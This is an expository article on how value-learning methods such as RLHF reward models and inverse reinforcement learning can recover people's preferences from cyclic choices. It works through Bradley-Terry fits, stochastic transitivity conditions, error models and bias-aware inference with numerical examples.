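# Recovering preferences from intransitive choices for value learning

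## What an intransitive choice is and why no utility function fits it

An intransitive choice is a set of choices that runs in a circle: someone picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Toyoda (2026) notes in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that researchers have reported such patterns in psychology experiments and e-sports results. Biologists have also looked for them in honey bees and gray jays. Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, statements or behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. Intransitive choices matter here because most value learning methods end by assigning one number to each option, and A's number cannot be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's all at once.

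### Preferences, utility and a proof in three lines

A preference relation is a list of ordered pairs in which the person prefers the first option to the second. The relation is transitive if, whenever the person prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. A cycle is a series of choices that breaks transitivity by returning to its start, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the person has picked a winner in every possible pair, any longer cycle includes three options that form a cycle themselves, so three options are enough to study the problem.

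A utility function, u, gives each option a number so that the person prefers A to B exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). Finding one is easy for someone who can rank a handful of options from worst to best, since the worst option gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on, but no utility function exists for someone whose preferences form a cycle.

1. Preferring A to B requires u(A) > u(B), and preferring B to C requires u(B) > u(C).
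2. "Greater than" is transitive for numbers, so u(A) > u(C).
3. Preferring C to A requires u(C) > u(A), which contradicts line 2.

The proof holds whatever the options are and however complicated the function is, so a larger neural network or another million comparisons would not produce a utility function that fits. The proof does not show that the person is irrational. The usual argument for that is the money pump, in which a trader repeatedly charges someone to swap one option for the next around the cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) points out that giving up transitivity puts the concept of utility in doubt, along with nearly every theory of choice that relies on it.

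### How a learner turns choices into numbers

Most value learning uses one of two families of methods. One is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. Like a utility function, a reward function assigns a number to each action or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. If a driver keeps taking the slow road along the coast, an IRL algorithm searches for a reward function under which the slow road is a good choice, perhaps one that gives weight to the view.

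Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on rewards learned from people's comparisons. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that an evaluator cannot put a meaningful score on a paragraph of text but can reliably say which of two responses is better. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe the standard procedure for language models in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Developers first fine-tune a model on good demonstrations. They then use people's pairwise comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response one number. Finally, they train the language model to earn high rewards without drifting far from where it started. Cycles in the comparisons first cause a problem in the second step, when the reward model converts comparisons between pairs into a single number for each response.

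RLHF uses stated preferences, which people express when someone asks them to choose in a survey, rate, rank or name a price. IRL usually uses revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do when the choice has consequences.

In either case the learner needs a rule that connects the hidden numbers to the visible choices. For comparisons the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference of their scores:

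p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and we can't learn from comparisons how good the options are in absolute terms. The model also gives each option the same score whatever it is compared with. This assumption excludes cycles. Raheja and Pochhi count transitivity among the model's key assumptions and say that people violate it in practice.

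The other common rule is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, scaled by a rationality parameter, β:

p(A) = exp(β r(A)) / (sum of exp(β r(X)) over every option X on offer)

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person picks the best option almost every time. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model with every score multiplied by β. The formula suits IRL because it covers any number of options, including whole courses of action.

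Boltzmann rationality also assumes that mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, and that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. For any β above zero, the option with the higher reward is always the more likely choice, so the model cannot represent a person who reliably picks the worse of two options. A learner that uses this model will infer from such a person's choices that the worse option is the better one.

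### The same question on different days

So far this section has treated a person's preferences as fixed. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) starts from the observation that the same person may choose differently when facing the same alternatives again. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence that someone's preferences are intransitive. Suppose someone has no preference among three options but must choose from each pair, and decides by tossing a coin. The three choices can come out in eight equally likely ways, two of which are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is one in four.

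Researchers therefore ask each question many times and define transitivity in terms of choice probabilities. For example, one person might face each pair from A, B and C twenty times and have to pick one option every time.

| Pair | Choices out of 20 | Proportion |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A 14, B 6 | p(A over B) = 0.70 |
| B or C | B 11, C 9 | p(B over C) = 0.55 |
| C or A | C 12, A 8 | p(C over A) = 0.60, so p(A over C) = 0.40 |

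The person mostly takes A over B, mostly takes B over C, and mostly takes C over A. With twenty trials, chance can shift the proportions considerably, and 11 out of 20 is barely distinguishable from a coin toss. Still, treating the proportions as the true probabilities shows which versions of transitivity they would break.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Under weak stochastic transitivity, the most natural translation of the rule, a person who chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time also chooses A over C at least half the time. Amos Tversky used this condition as his standard in the 1969 experiment that made intransitive choice famous. The person in the table violates this condition, since 0.70 and 0.55 are both above one half and 0.40 is below.

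Weak stochastic transitivity rules out only cycles among majority choices, so it treats a probability of 0.51 exactly like one of 0.99. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) shows that the condition holds exactly when there is a utility function u such that the person chooses A over B at least half the time if and only if u(A) is at least u(B). The three-line proof therefore also applies to majority choices. No utility function fits those in the table, even when the person isn't expected to choose consistently from one trial to the next.

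The failure also rules out models that give each option a fixed utility and add random noise to it at every choice, provided that the noise on each option is independent and follows the same distribution. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that such models always satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The noise is as likely to favour one option as the other, so the option with the higher utility must win at least half the time, and utilities can be ranked. The Bradley-Terry model belongs to this class.

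The Bradley-Terry model has a stricter requirement, called strong stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, they must choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two proportions. This is because A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, and neither of those is negative, so the sum is at least as large as each of them. The odds also multiply, so with 0.70 for A over B and 0.55 for B over C, the person should choose A over C with probability 0.74. The person in the table did so with a frequency of 0.40.

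Choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. Si gives an example from an experiment on snacks, with choices pooled across many people. They chose KitKat over M&M's with a frequency of 0.84, M&M's over Fruit Snacks with 0.58, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks with only 0.61. The majority choices form a ranking, so weak stochastic transitivity holds, but strong stochastic transitivity fails because 0.61 is well below 0.84. One explanation is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. Another is that some people always want chocolate and others always want fruit, and that most people prefer KitKat when both options are chocolate. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes strong stochastic transitivity as a very demanding condition that numerous experiments have refuted. A learner built on the Bradley-Terry model is therefore wrong about many people whose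 choices contain no cycle.

### The triangle inequality

Weak stochastic transitivity has a defect, which Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate with a story about a doctoral student named Jim. At each meeting with his adviser, Jim offers her a choice between two of three places on campus: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). After thirty offers of each pair, she has picked A over B, B over C, and C over A twenty times each, and Jim starts to wonder whether she is rational.

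She explains that she always picks the place closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches beside A, and the order by distance is A, B, C. On Wednesdays she teaches beside B, and the order is B, C, A. On Fridays she teaches near C, and the order is C, A, B. Two of the three orders put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A, so the totals form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, with days in place of voters. Her combined choices violate weak stochastic transitivity even though her preferences are transitive on each day.

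The triangle inequality avoids this mistake. It is a condition that any mixture of transitive orderings must satisfy, however often the person switches between them:

p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1

For example, the adviser of Jim's friend Bob picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. If he too were going by distance, A would be farther than B on at most 10% of days, and B farther than C on at most 10% of days. On the remaining days, at least 80% of the total, A would be closer than B and B closer than C, so A would be closer than C and he would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. His sum is 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.70 = 1.10, which is over the limit, so no set of transitive orderings could have produced his choices.

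Bob's adviser satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails the triangle inequality, while Jim's does the reverse, with a sum of exactly 1, so neither condition implies the other. Of all possible combinations of the three probabilities, three quarters satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but only two thirds satisfy the triangle inequality in all its versions (it has to hold however the letters are assigned to the options).

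The person in the table is in the same position as Jim's adviser. The majority choices form a cycle, but 0.70 + 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.85, which is below 1, and the other versions of the inequality also hold. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, for up to five options these inequalities are sufficient as well as necessary for a mixture of rankings to fit, provided that the rankings allow no ties. Some mixture would therefore reproduce the table exactly, but it may not be what produced the table, since a person with a truly cyclic preference who sometimes chose by mistake could have made the same sixty choices.

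### Five views of the same sixty choices

What a learner should recover from the table depends on what caused the cycle. If the cycle is noise, the person has one utility function, and the learner should estimate it from the noisy choices. If it comes from a systematic error, such as neglecting a feature that matters to the person, a learner with the right model of that error could infer what the person wanted. If the person moves between several transitive orderings, as Jim's adviser does, the learner should recover those orderings and how often each one applies. If the preference is itself cyclic, the learner needs a general preference model, which scores pairs of options instead of single options. On the most cautious view, the choices are partly usable, and the learner should apply a rule that extracts the consistent part and commits to nothing about the rest.

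## The view that cycles are noise around one utility

On this view, the person has a single utility function, and the cycle in the sixty choices appears only because some of their answers happened to be wrong.

### The case for a single scale

People sometimes mistakenly choose the option they like less. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, notes that a participant choosing between two gambles must read both, evaluate both, remember one while judging the other, and press the intended button. Any of these steps can go wrong. He compares the task to judging which of two gold coins is heavier by lifting each once. About 20% of the time, people will judge a 100-gram coin to be heavier than a 105-gram coin. If they then take the lighter coin, they still prefer more gold and have only misjudged the weights.

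A single scale also explains many choices. Birnbaum describes an experiment in which people chose twice between every pair of five gambles. Of the 183 participants whose answers were most consistent between the two occasions, 141 followed the same ranking. Selecting consistent people inflates the figure, but someone whose choices formed the same cycle both times would also have counted as consistent.

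The remaining argument is convenience. Once every response has a reward, the best policy under the standard RLHF objective has a simple formula, which Raheja and Pochhi set out:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / penalty strength)

The penalty discourages the model from drifting from the starting model. The formula requires one number per response, so a developer who accepts that preferences are cyclic needs a different objective. This is a good reason to want people to have a single utility function, but it isn't evidence that they do.

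### Noise added to utilities

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the oldest error model in 1927. At every comparison, it adds new, normally distributed random noise to each option's fixed utility. If A's utility exceeds B's by one standard deviation of the combined noise, the person picks A 84% of the time.

Changing the shape of the noise gives the Bradley-Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it as a special case of a model that gives each response a random score. The classic derivation uses independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer upper tail. The difference between two such noise terms follows a logistic distribution, which is why the Bradley-Terry formula contains the logistic function.

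The same noise gives Boltzmann rationality. If the person multiplies each reward by β, adds independent Gumbel noise and picks the option with the largest total, the choice probabilities match the Boltzmann formula exactly. An IRL algorithm can therefore treat a driver's occasional trip down the motorway as noise around a preference for the coast road.

All three models make errors more common when the options are close in utility, and all three assume that there would be no cycles without the noise. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, conclude that such models can't be the framework for testing transitivity, because they assume it.

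### A fixed chance of a slip

A simpler model leaves out the distances. The person has a true answer to each question and gives the other answer with a fixed probability e, below one half.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the slip rate is 10% on every question. To produce the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, the person must answer the first two questions correctly and slip on the third:

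0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081

The reverse cycle is B over A, C over B, A over C. This takes two slips and one correct answer:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009

In a thousand rounds of three questions, we should therefore expect a person with perfectly transitive preferences to produce about 81 cycles in one direction and 9 in the other. Researchers in several earlier experiments had treated this kind of imbalance as evidence of intransitive preference, reasoning that random errors should produce both cycles equally often. Birnbaum and Schmidt point out that random errors need not have this effect. The two cycles would be equally common if people's true orders were evenly spread over the six possible rankings, but in many experiments most people share one or two orders.

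Even a very lopsided split between the two possible cycles may not show that anyone has cyclic preferences. Birnbaum and Schmidt take an example from a 1991 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in which 200 people each made three choices between gambles. Forty-six of them chose in one cycle and nobody chose in the other. Perhaps 23% of the participants had a cyclic preference and nobody made mistakes. Or perhaps everybody had transitive preferences and the error rates on the three questions were 1%, 9% and 31%. Both explanations predict 46 people in the first cycle and at most one in the second. A transitive population with the same error rate on every question doesn't fit the data, since the best version of that explanation predicts only 23 people in the first cycle and four or five in the second.

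So the conclusion depends on whether slip rates may differ between questions. Sopher and Gigliotti (1993), in *Intransitive cycles*, allowed them to differ but assumed that everyone was transitive. A researcher who drops that assumption too has more unknowns than the data can determine. Three questions have eight possible patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model has ten unknowns: three slip rates and seven independent proportions for the eight possible true patterns.

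### Estimating slips from repeated answers

Birnbaum's true-and-error model solves this problem by asking each question twice in the same round, with other questions in between. The model assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a round and that the slips are independent. It allows the true preferences to be either transitive or cyclic.

Let p be the probability that the person truly prefers A to B, and e the slip rate on that question. The person can choose A both times by preferring A and not slipping, or by preferring B and slipping twice:

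p(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

To switch from one answer to the other, the person must slip exactly once, whichever option they truly prefer:

p(switch) = 2e(1 − e)

The second formula doesn't contain p, so the researcher can calculate the slip rate e from how often people switch, without assuming anything about what they prefer or whether their preferences are transitive. In Birnbaum's example, people switch 18% of the time, so e must be 0.10, because 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18. Birnbaum and Schmidt estimated slip rates from 2% to 16%, depending on the question and the experiment, so assuming one slip rate for every question would have been wrong.

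Given the slip rates, the researcher can calculate how often each true pattern would produce each pattern of answers, then find the mixture of true patterns that best fits the data. Asking three questions twice gives 64 possible combinations of answers, which is more than enough to estimate ten unknowns. The transitive version of the model sets the proportions of the two cyclic patterns to zero. If that makes the fit significantly worse, slips alone can't account for the cycles.

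The person in the running example chose B over C 11 times out of 20. That total is compatible with a true preference for B throughout and a slip rate of 45%, or with a true preference for B in eleven rounds and C in nine, with no slips. If the question were asked twice in the same round, the two answers would disagree about half the time in the first case and always agree in the second.

### Why Bradley-Terry scores follow total wins

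Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, so its answer for the sixty choices matters most in practice. The fit chooses the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Write w(A,B) for the number of times the person chose A over B, and n(A,B) for the number of times they faced that pair. The logarithm of the probability of all the choices, known as the log-likelihood, is

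L = sum of w(X,Y) × ln p(X over Y), over every ordered pair of options

At the best scores, a tiny change in A's score leaves L unchanged. The derivative of L with respect to r(A) is the number of times A won minus the number of times the model predicts that it would win. Setting this to zero gives

wins of A = sum of n(A,Y) × p(A over Y), over every other option Y

The fitted model therefore reproduces each option's total wins exactly, though it may not reproduce the results for any single pair. Suppose the person faced every pair equally often, as in the table. If A has a higher score than C, the model predicts more wins for A than for C against any third option, and more wins for A when the two are compared directly. A's predicted total is then higher than C's, and because predicted totals equal actual totals, the scores rank the options by number of wins.

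Voting theorists call a ranking by total pairwise wins the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves the same result for reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. The argument works only for a curve that always rises, as the logistic curve does. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) shows that when the curve has flat stretches, options with different scores can tie on predicted wins.

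The Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by total wins whether or not the person has a utility function. People usually describe the fit as an estimate of hidden utilities, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, but the derivation does not assume that these utilities exist. The same paper cautions that real reward models only approximate this ranking rule, because they are trained on a small sample of the possible comparisons and must fit one function to many prompts and responses.

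### The scores for the sixty choices

In the running example, A won 22 times (14 against B and 8 against C), C won 21 times and B won 17 times. The scores, set to sum to zero, are about 0.13 for A, 0.07 for C and −0.20 for B, so the recovered order is A, C, B.

This order contradicts two of the three majorities, although a ranking only has to contradict one in a cycle like this. The person mostly took C over A and B over C, while the scores put A above C and C above B. A comes first because it beat B by such a wide margin, even though it lost to C.

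| Choice | Observed out of 20 | Predicted by the fitted scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 14 | 11.7 | 2.3 |
| B over C | 11 | 8.7 | 2.3 |
| C over A | 12 | 9.7 | 2.3 |

The differences are all the same size and point the same way round the circle. The scores account for everything in the table that a difference of scores can express, and the remainder is a pure cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) states more generally that when every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit to intransitive data still recovers the score-difference part, although the model is wrong about the rest.

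Optimisation can turn small differences in score into large differences in behaviour. Suppose a language model initially gives the three responses equally often, and the developer sets the penalty strength to 0.1. By the formula in Raheja and Pochhi's survey, the trained model would produce A 65% of the time, C 33% and B 2%, even though the person chose B over C more often than not.

The best option also depends on the noise model. If the slip rate is the same for every question, the most probable true order is the one that matches the most choices. Here that order is C, A, B, which matches 35 of the 60 choices and implies a slip rate of 42%. Bradley-Terry ranks A first instead, so someone who is sure that the cycle is noise still has to decide what kind of noise it is.

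### Testing the fit

A learner can check whether the leftover cycle is larger than chance would produce. The usual measure is the likelihood-ratio statistic, G, which Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, also uses to judge his own model:

G = 2 × sum of observed × ln(observed / predicted)

The sum covers both possible answers to each of the three questions. For the table, G is about 3.36.

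To interpret this number, we need the degrees of freedom, which count the ways the data could depart from the model. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) observes that under Bradley-Terry, two of the three probabilities determine the third, so the data can depart from the model in only one way. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) gives the general count for its tests as the number of pairs compared, minus the number of options, plus one. Here that is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

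With one degree of freedom, G exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time when the model is right. It is 3.36 or more about 7% of the time, so by the usual standard the learner would keep the model. But if the person had chosen in the same proportions with 100 repetitions of each pair, G would be about 16.8, and the learner would reject the model because a value that high would occur by chance less than once in 20,000 tries.

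Twenty repetitions are too few to give strong evidence for or against noise around one utility. If the proportions in the table were the person's true probabilities, a test with 20 repetitions would detect the misfit only about 45% of the time, compared with about 98% for a test with 100. A person whose true scores were the fitted ones would still produce a majority cycle, in either direction, in roughly one in ten sets of sixty choices.

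Rejecting Bradley-Terry at 100 repetitions would rule out the link it assumes between distance in utility and error rate, but not noise around a single order. Suppose the true order is C, A, B, and each question can have its own slip rate of up to one half. Slip rates of 40% for C against A and 30% for A against B reproduce two of the three proportions exactly. The third doesn't fit exactly, because the person chose B over C 55 times out of 100 and the model allows at most 50 on average. But G is then only about 1.0, which is too small to reject the model.

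Developers rarely run any such test. Singh and Davidov describe the assumption that score differences explain comparisons as "rarely verified in practice". Their tests are for comparisons with numerical results, such as the margin of victory in a match. They applied the tests to nine seasons of American professional basketball and rejected the assumption at the 5% level in every season. They also found that the traditional method, counting three-way cycles, can miss most violations. In a simulation with 30 options and two overlapping cycles, it detected the violation 8% of the time, while their own test detected it 82% of the time.

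No test can detect a cycle unless the comparisons form a closed loop. If a person compares A with B and B with C but never C with A, scores can match both results perfectly even if the person's preferences are cyclic. A dataset with one pair of responses per prompt contains no loops within a prompt, so a good fit to it is not evidence that people's preferences are transitive.

### Cycles that come back

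The main objection to the noise view is that independent noise can't produce stable cycles. If the noise is new at every choice, a cycle that appears once is unlikely to recur the next time. *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2011) proves that if a person draws a new random value for each option at every comparison and picks the higher one, the probability of a cycle is at most 8/27, or about 30%. This kind of noise therefore can't explain a person who repeats the same cycle in most of a long series of rounds.

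Slips can explain only a limited number of repeated cycles. With a true order of A, B, C and a slip rate of 10%, the chance of showing the more common cycle in two separate rounds is 0.081², or less than 1%. In one set of three gambles that Birnbaum reanalysed in 2020, 26 of 100 people chose in the same cycle on both occasions. If everyone had been transitive, slips could produce at most 25 on average, and only if everyone chose at random on one question and never slipped on the other two. The true-and-error model fits that set badly, because many more people abandoned the cycle on the second occasion than adopted it. In two other sets, where 12 and 17 people repeated the cycle, the model fits well but its transitive version still fails. David Butler, one of the original experimenters, replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors* (2020) that the reanalysis generally supports the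 evidence for cycles.

Defenders of the noise view answer that such cases are rare. Birnbaum and Schmidt found that very few people in their experiments repeated a cycle, and they argue that anyone who thinks intransitive models describe more than 5% or 10% of people should bear the burden of proof. *Risky decision making* also reports that very few participants, if any, had truly intransitive preferences when tested for the cycles that should appear if people ignore small differences between gambles. Defenders can add that a person like Jim's adviser, who moves between transitive orders, has no cyclic preference either, but they then give up the claim that there is only one utility function.

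The reply reasonably defends noise as a starting assumption for most people and most questions. It doesn't help with the exceptions, where averaging more of a person's answers only makes the learner more confident in the wrong scores. To recognise an exception, the learner needs to know which answers came from the same round. The table records only totals, so the person could have gone round the full cycle in anywhere from zero to eleven of the twenty rounds.

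## The view that cycles are systematic errors that a model of the chooser can undo

People's choices go wrong in regular ways. They take a small reward now over a larger one soon, overestimate their control over chance events, and overprice long shots. If a cycle comes from an error like these, the person may still have a single utility function, and a learner with the right model of the error can recover it from the choices. Similarly, if a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too heavy, averaging more readings won't help, but anyone who knows about the fault can subtract two kilos and do as well as with a perfect scale.

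### A rule that ignores small differences

The lexicographic semiorder is one error model that produces cycles. It is a rule for choosing between options that differ on more than one attribute. The person first compares the options on the attribute they consider most important. If the difference is larger than some threshold, they take the better option. If not, they ignore the difference and compare the options on another attribute. Amos Tversky designed the gambles in his 1969 experiment with this rule in mind.

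Suppose that the three options in the running example are gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $50 | $15.00 |
| B | 36% | $45 | $16.20 |
| C | 42% | $40 | $16.80 |

Suppose a person compares options first by the chance of winning, ignoring differences of less than 10 percentage points, and then by the prize. The chances of A and B differ by only 6 points, so the person chooses A for its larger prize. They choose B over C for the same reason. But the chances of A and C differ by 12 points, so they choose C over A for its better chance. These choices form a cycle without any random mistakes, because the person ignores each 6-point difference but not the 12-point difference they add up to.

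A learner that assumes some lexicographic semiorder can work backwards. With these gambles there are only six cases.

| Attribute compared first | Threshold | Resulting choices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Below 6 points | Ranking C, B, A |
| Chance | At least 6 but below 12 points | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Chance | 12 points or more | Ranking A, B, C |
| Prize | Below $5 | Ranking A, B, C |
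| Prize | At least $5 but below $10 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| Prize | $10 or more | Ranking C, B, A |

Only one case matches the direction of the cycle, so the learner can infer that the person compares chances first and that the threshold is at least 6 points and below 12. The learner can narrow this range by offering two gambles whose chances differ by 9 points, with the larger prize on the less likely one. If the person chooses the gamble with the larger prize, the threshold is at least 9. Each further question of this kind can halve the remaining range.

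A Bradley-Terry model learns nothing from the same person's choices. If they follow the rule every time, each gamble wins exactly half of its comparisons, so all three scores are equal and the model gives each gamble in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, even though the person's choices are completely predictable.

The sixty choices in the running example are less tidy, and the rule matches only 37 of them. If the person follows the rule but slips equally often on every question, this implies a slip rate of 38%. Even so, the sixty choices are about three times as probable under this model as under the fitted Bradley-Terry scores, which are so close together that every prediction is close to 50%. A factor of three is weak evidence, especially for a rule picked after seeing the cycle. With 100 repetitions of each pair and the same proportions, the factor would be over 300.

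A fairer test is to predict choices between new gambles. If the chances of winning were 30%, 45% and 60%, every difference would exceed the threshold, and the person should always take the better chance. If they were 30%, 33% and 36%, no difference would exceed it, and the person should always take the larger prize. If the choices were instead noise around a single utility, there would be no reason to expect a reliable cycle only at the middle spacing.

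The rule describes how the person chooses, but the learner still has to work out what the person wants, and the same choices fit more than one answer. Perhaps they want to win as much money as possible on average, and overlook small differences in chance because comparing them is tedious. Their real order is then C, B, A, and the gamble that Bradley-Terry ranks first is the worst of the three. Or perhaps they really don't care about a few percentage points, and there is no error to correct.

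### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

A learner rarely knows someone's errors in advance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) try to infer these errors together with the person's preferences and beliefs. Their program starts with many possible people, each with their own utilities, beliefs, tendency to discount the future and amount of random noise. It calculates how likely each of them would have been to act as the observed person did, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the likelier ones.

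The bias in question is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where a larger k means a more impatient person. Someone with this bias may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On the thirtieth day they change their mind and take the $100, so no fixed ranking of the two payments fits both choices.

The paper's main example is Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian cafe instead of a nearby doughnut shop, but passes another branch of the same doughnut shop on the way and gives in. To see how much a learner can infer from this, suppose that k is 1, the first doughnut shop is two steps from her starting point, and the cafe is five steps away. Alice sets out for the cafe only if its value divided by 6 is greater than the value of the doughnuts divided by 3, so she must value the cafe more than twice as much as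 the doughnuts. When she reaches the second doughnut shop, the cafe is still two steps away. She stops there only if the doughnuts are worth more to her than the cafe's value divided by 3, so she must value the cafe less than three times as much. The learner can therefore infer that she values the cafe between two and three times as much as the doughnuts. If she had preferred the cafe and had no such bias, she would have gone there, and the learner would have found out only that she preferred it.

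Alice doesn't foresee that she will give in. The program also allows for people who do foresee it and take a longer route to avoid the doughnuts. But someone might also take the longer route because it passes a noodle shop and they don't know the shop is closed. The program gives each explanation a probability.

In the hardest case, the observed person eats doughnuts on two trips and takes the longer route to the cafe on a third. A model with no time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the third trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe, because the detour looks like an attempt to avoid temptation. This probability depends partly on the prior, and it rises if the prior makes heavy noise less likely.

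The researchers then compared the program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought that the person preferred the cafe, which is compatible with an even split given the margin of error of 7 percentage points. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of a single trip and rated temptation highest, but they had already seen other trips that pointed to the cafe. Another 71 people, who had not seen those other trips, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The program and these 71 people agreed on the three leading explanations.

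This is good evidence that the program reasons about behaviour somewhat as people do. But the person on the map was fictional and had no real preferences to check against, so the result isn't evidence that either the program or people get the answer right. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

### Errors that depend on the options on offer

Some regular errors appear only when a third option is available. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give an example in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, where people choose between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% choose Paris and 30% London. Adding a London trip without coffee might raise the share choosing London with coffee to 40%. Boltzmann rationality can't represent this, because under that model a new option can only lower the shares of the others.

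The explanation comes from computational rationality, the theory that people choose as well as their limited perception and calculation allow. In this model, a person has only rough impressions of how good each option is overall and of which option is better on each attribute. Options that differ on an attribute by no more than a set tolerance count as equal on it, much as in the lexicographic semiorder. The person combines these impressions and picks the option with the highest expected utility. London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, which is some evidence that London with coffee is a good option.

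Exact calculations with this model take too long, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them. They then fitted the model to four datasets of human choices about hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties. Its prediction loss was roughly 1% to 6% lower than Bradley-Terry's on all four. A purely statistical model, which learns from data how the set of options changes the weight of each attribute, did even better on the districts and the cars. A combination of the two approaches matched or beat every other model on every dataset except the cars. Bradley-Terry clearly misses a regularity in how people choose, but the statistical model's success leaves open whether limited perception is the right explanation.

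### Separating goals from false beliefs

If someone has a false belief, a learner can infer the wrong goal from their choices. Suppose a person watches short clips of chess games and usually prefers the ones in which their side captures the queen. A learner that looks only at what happens in each clip might infer that the goal is to capture queens, when the person wants to win and thinks capturing the queen helps.

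Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a choice model that deals with this problem. A partial trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions that stops before the task is over, like one of the chess clips. The model scores it by adding up the rewards along the way, r, and then adding V, the further reward that the person expects from the point where it stops. The choice rule is Bradley-Terry, with each trajectory's score given by

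score = sum of r along the trajectory + V(final situation)

The learner estimates r and V together, and can separate them because r counts at every step while V counts only once, at the end. If two trajectories end in the same place, the V terms cancel and the choice depends only on the rewards. A proof in the paper shows that r then captures the person's goals even if their expectations are wrong, provided they think each trajectory has only a temporary effect on what happens afterwards.

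Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer when all the trajectories ended in the same place. The simulated people chose by exactly the formula the learner assumed, so the experiment shows only that recovery is possible when the model is right. The model also gives each trajectory a single score, so it can correct for a false belief but can't represent a cycle among three trajectories.

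### When errors reveal more than rational behaviour

The learner found out something from Alice's lapse that it could not have learned from a consistent person's behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, find that this is common in simulations, as long as the learner has the right model of the error.

One of their simulations involves drivers who differ in how much they value speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whatever their preference, so watching this driver reveals almost nothing about it. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but otherwise swerves off the road to overtake. The short-sighted driver's behaviour provides about half the information needed to identify which of four possible preferences the driver has, compared with less than 1% for the far-sighted driver's.

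Random errors can help in the same way. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses the better of two options more often the larger its advantage, so the learner can estimate the advantage from the choice frequencies. A perfectly rational person would choose the better option every time, however small its advantage. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a learner can identify the reward completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour but can learn nothing about it from perfectly rational behaviour.

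They also simulated people in 20 small random environments, with biases including optimism, an illusion of control and several kinds of short-sightedness. With enough data, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which it made people more informative than fully rational people.

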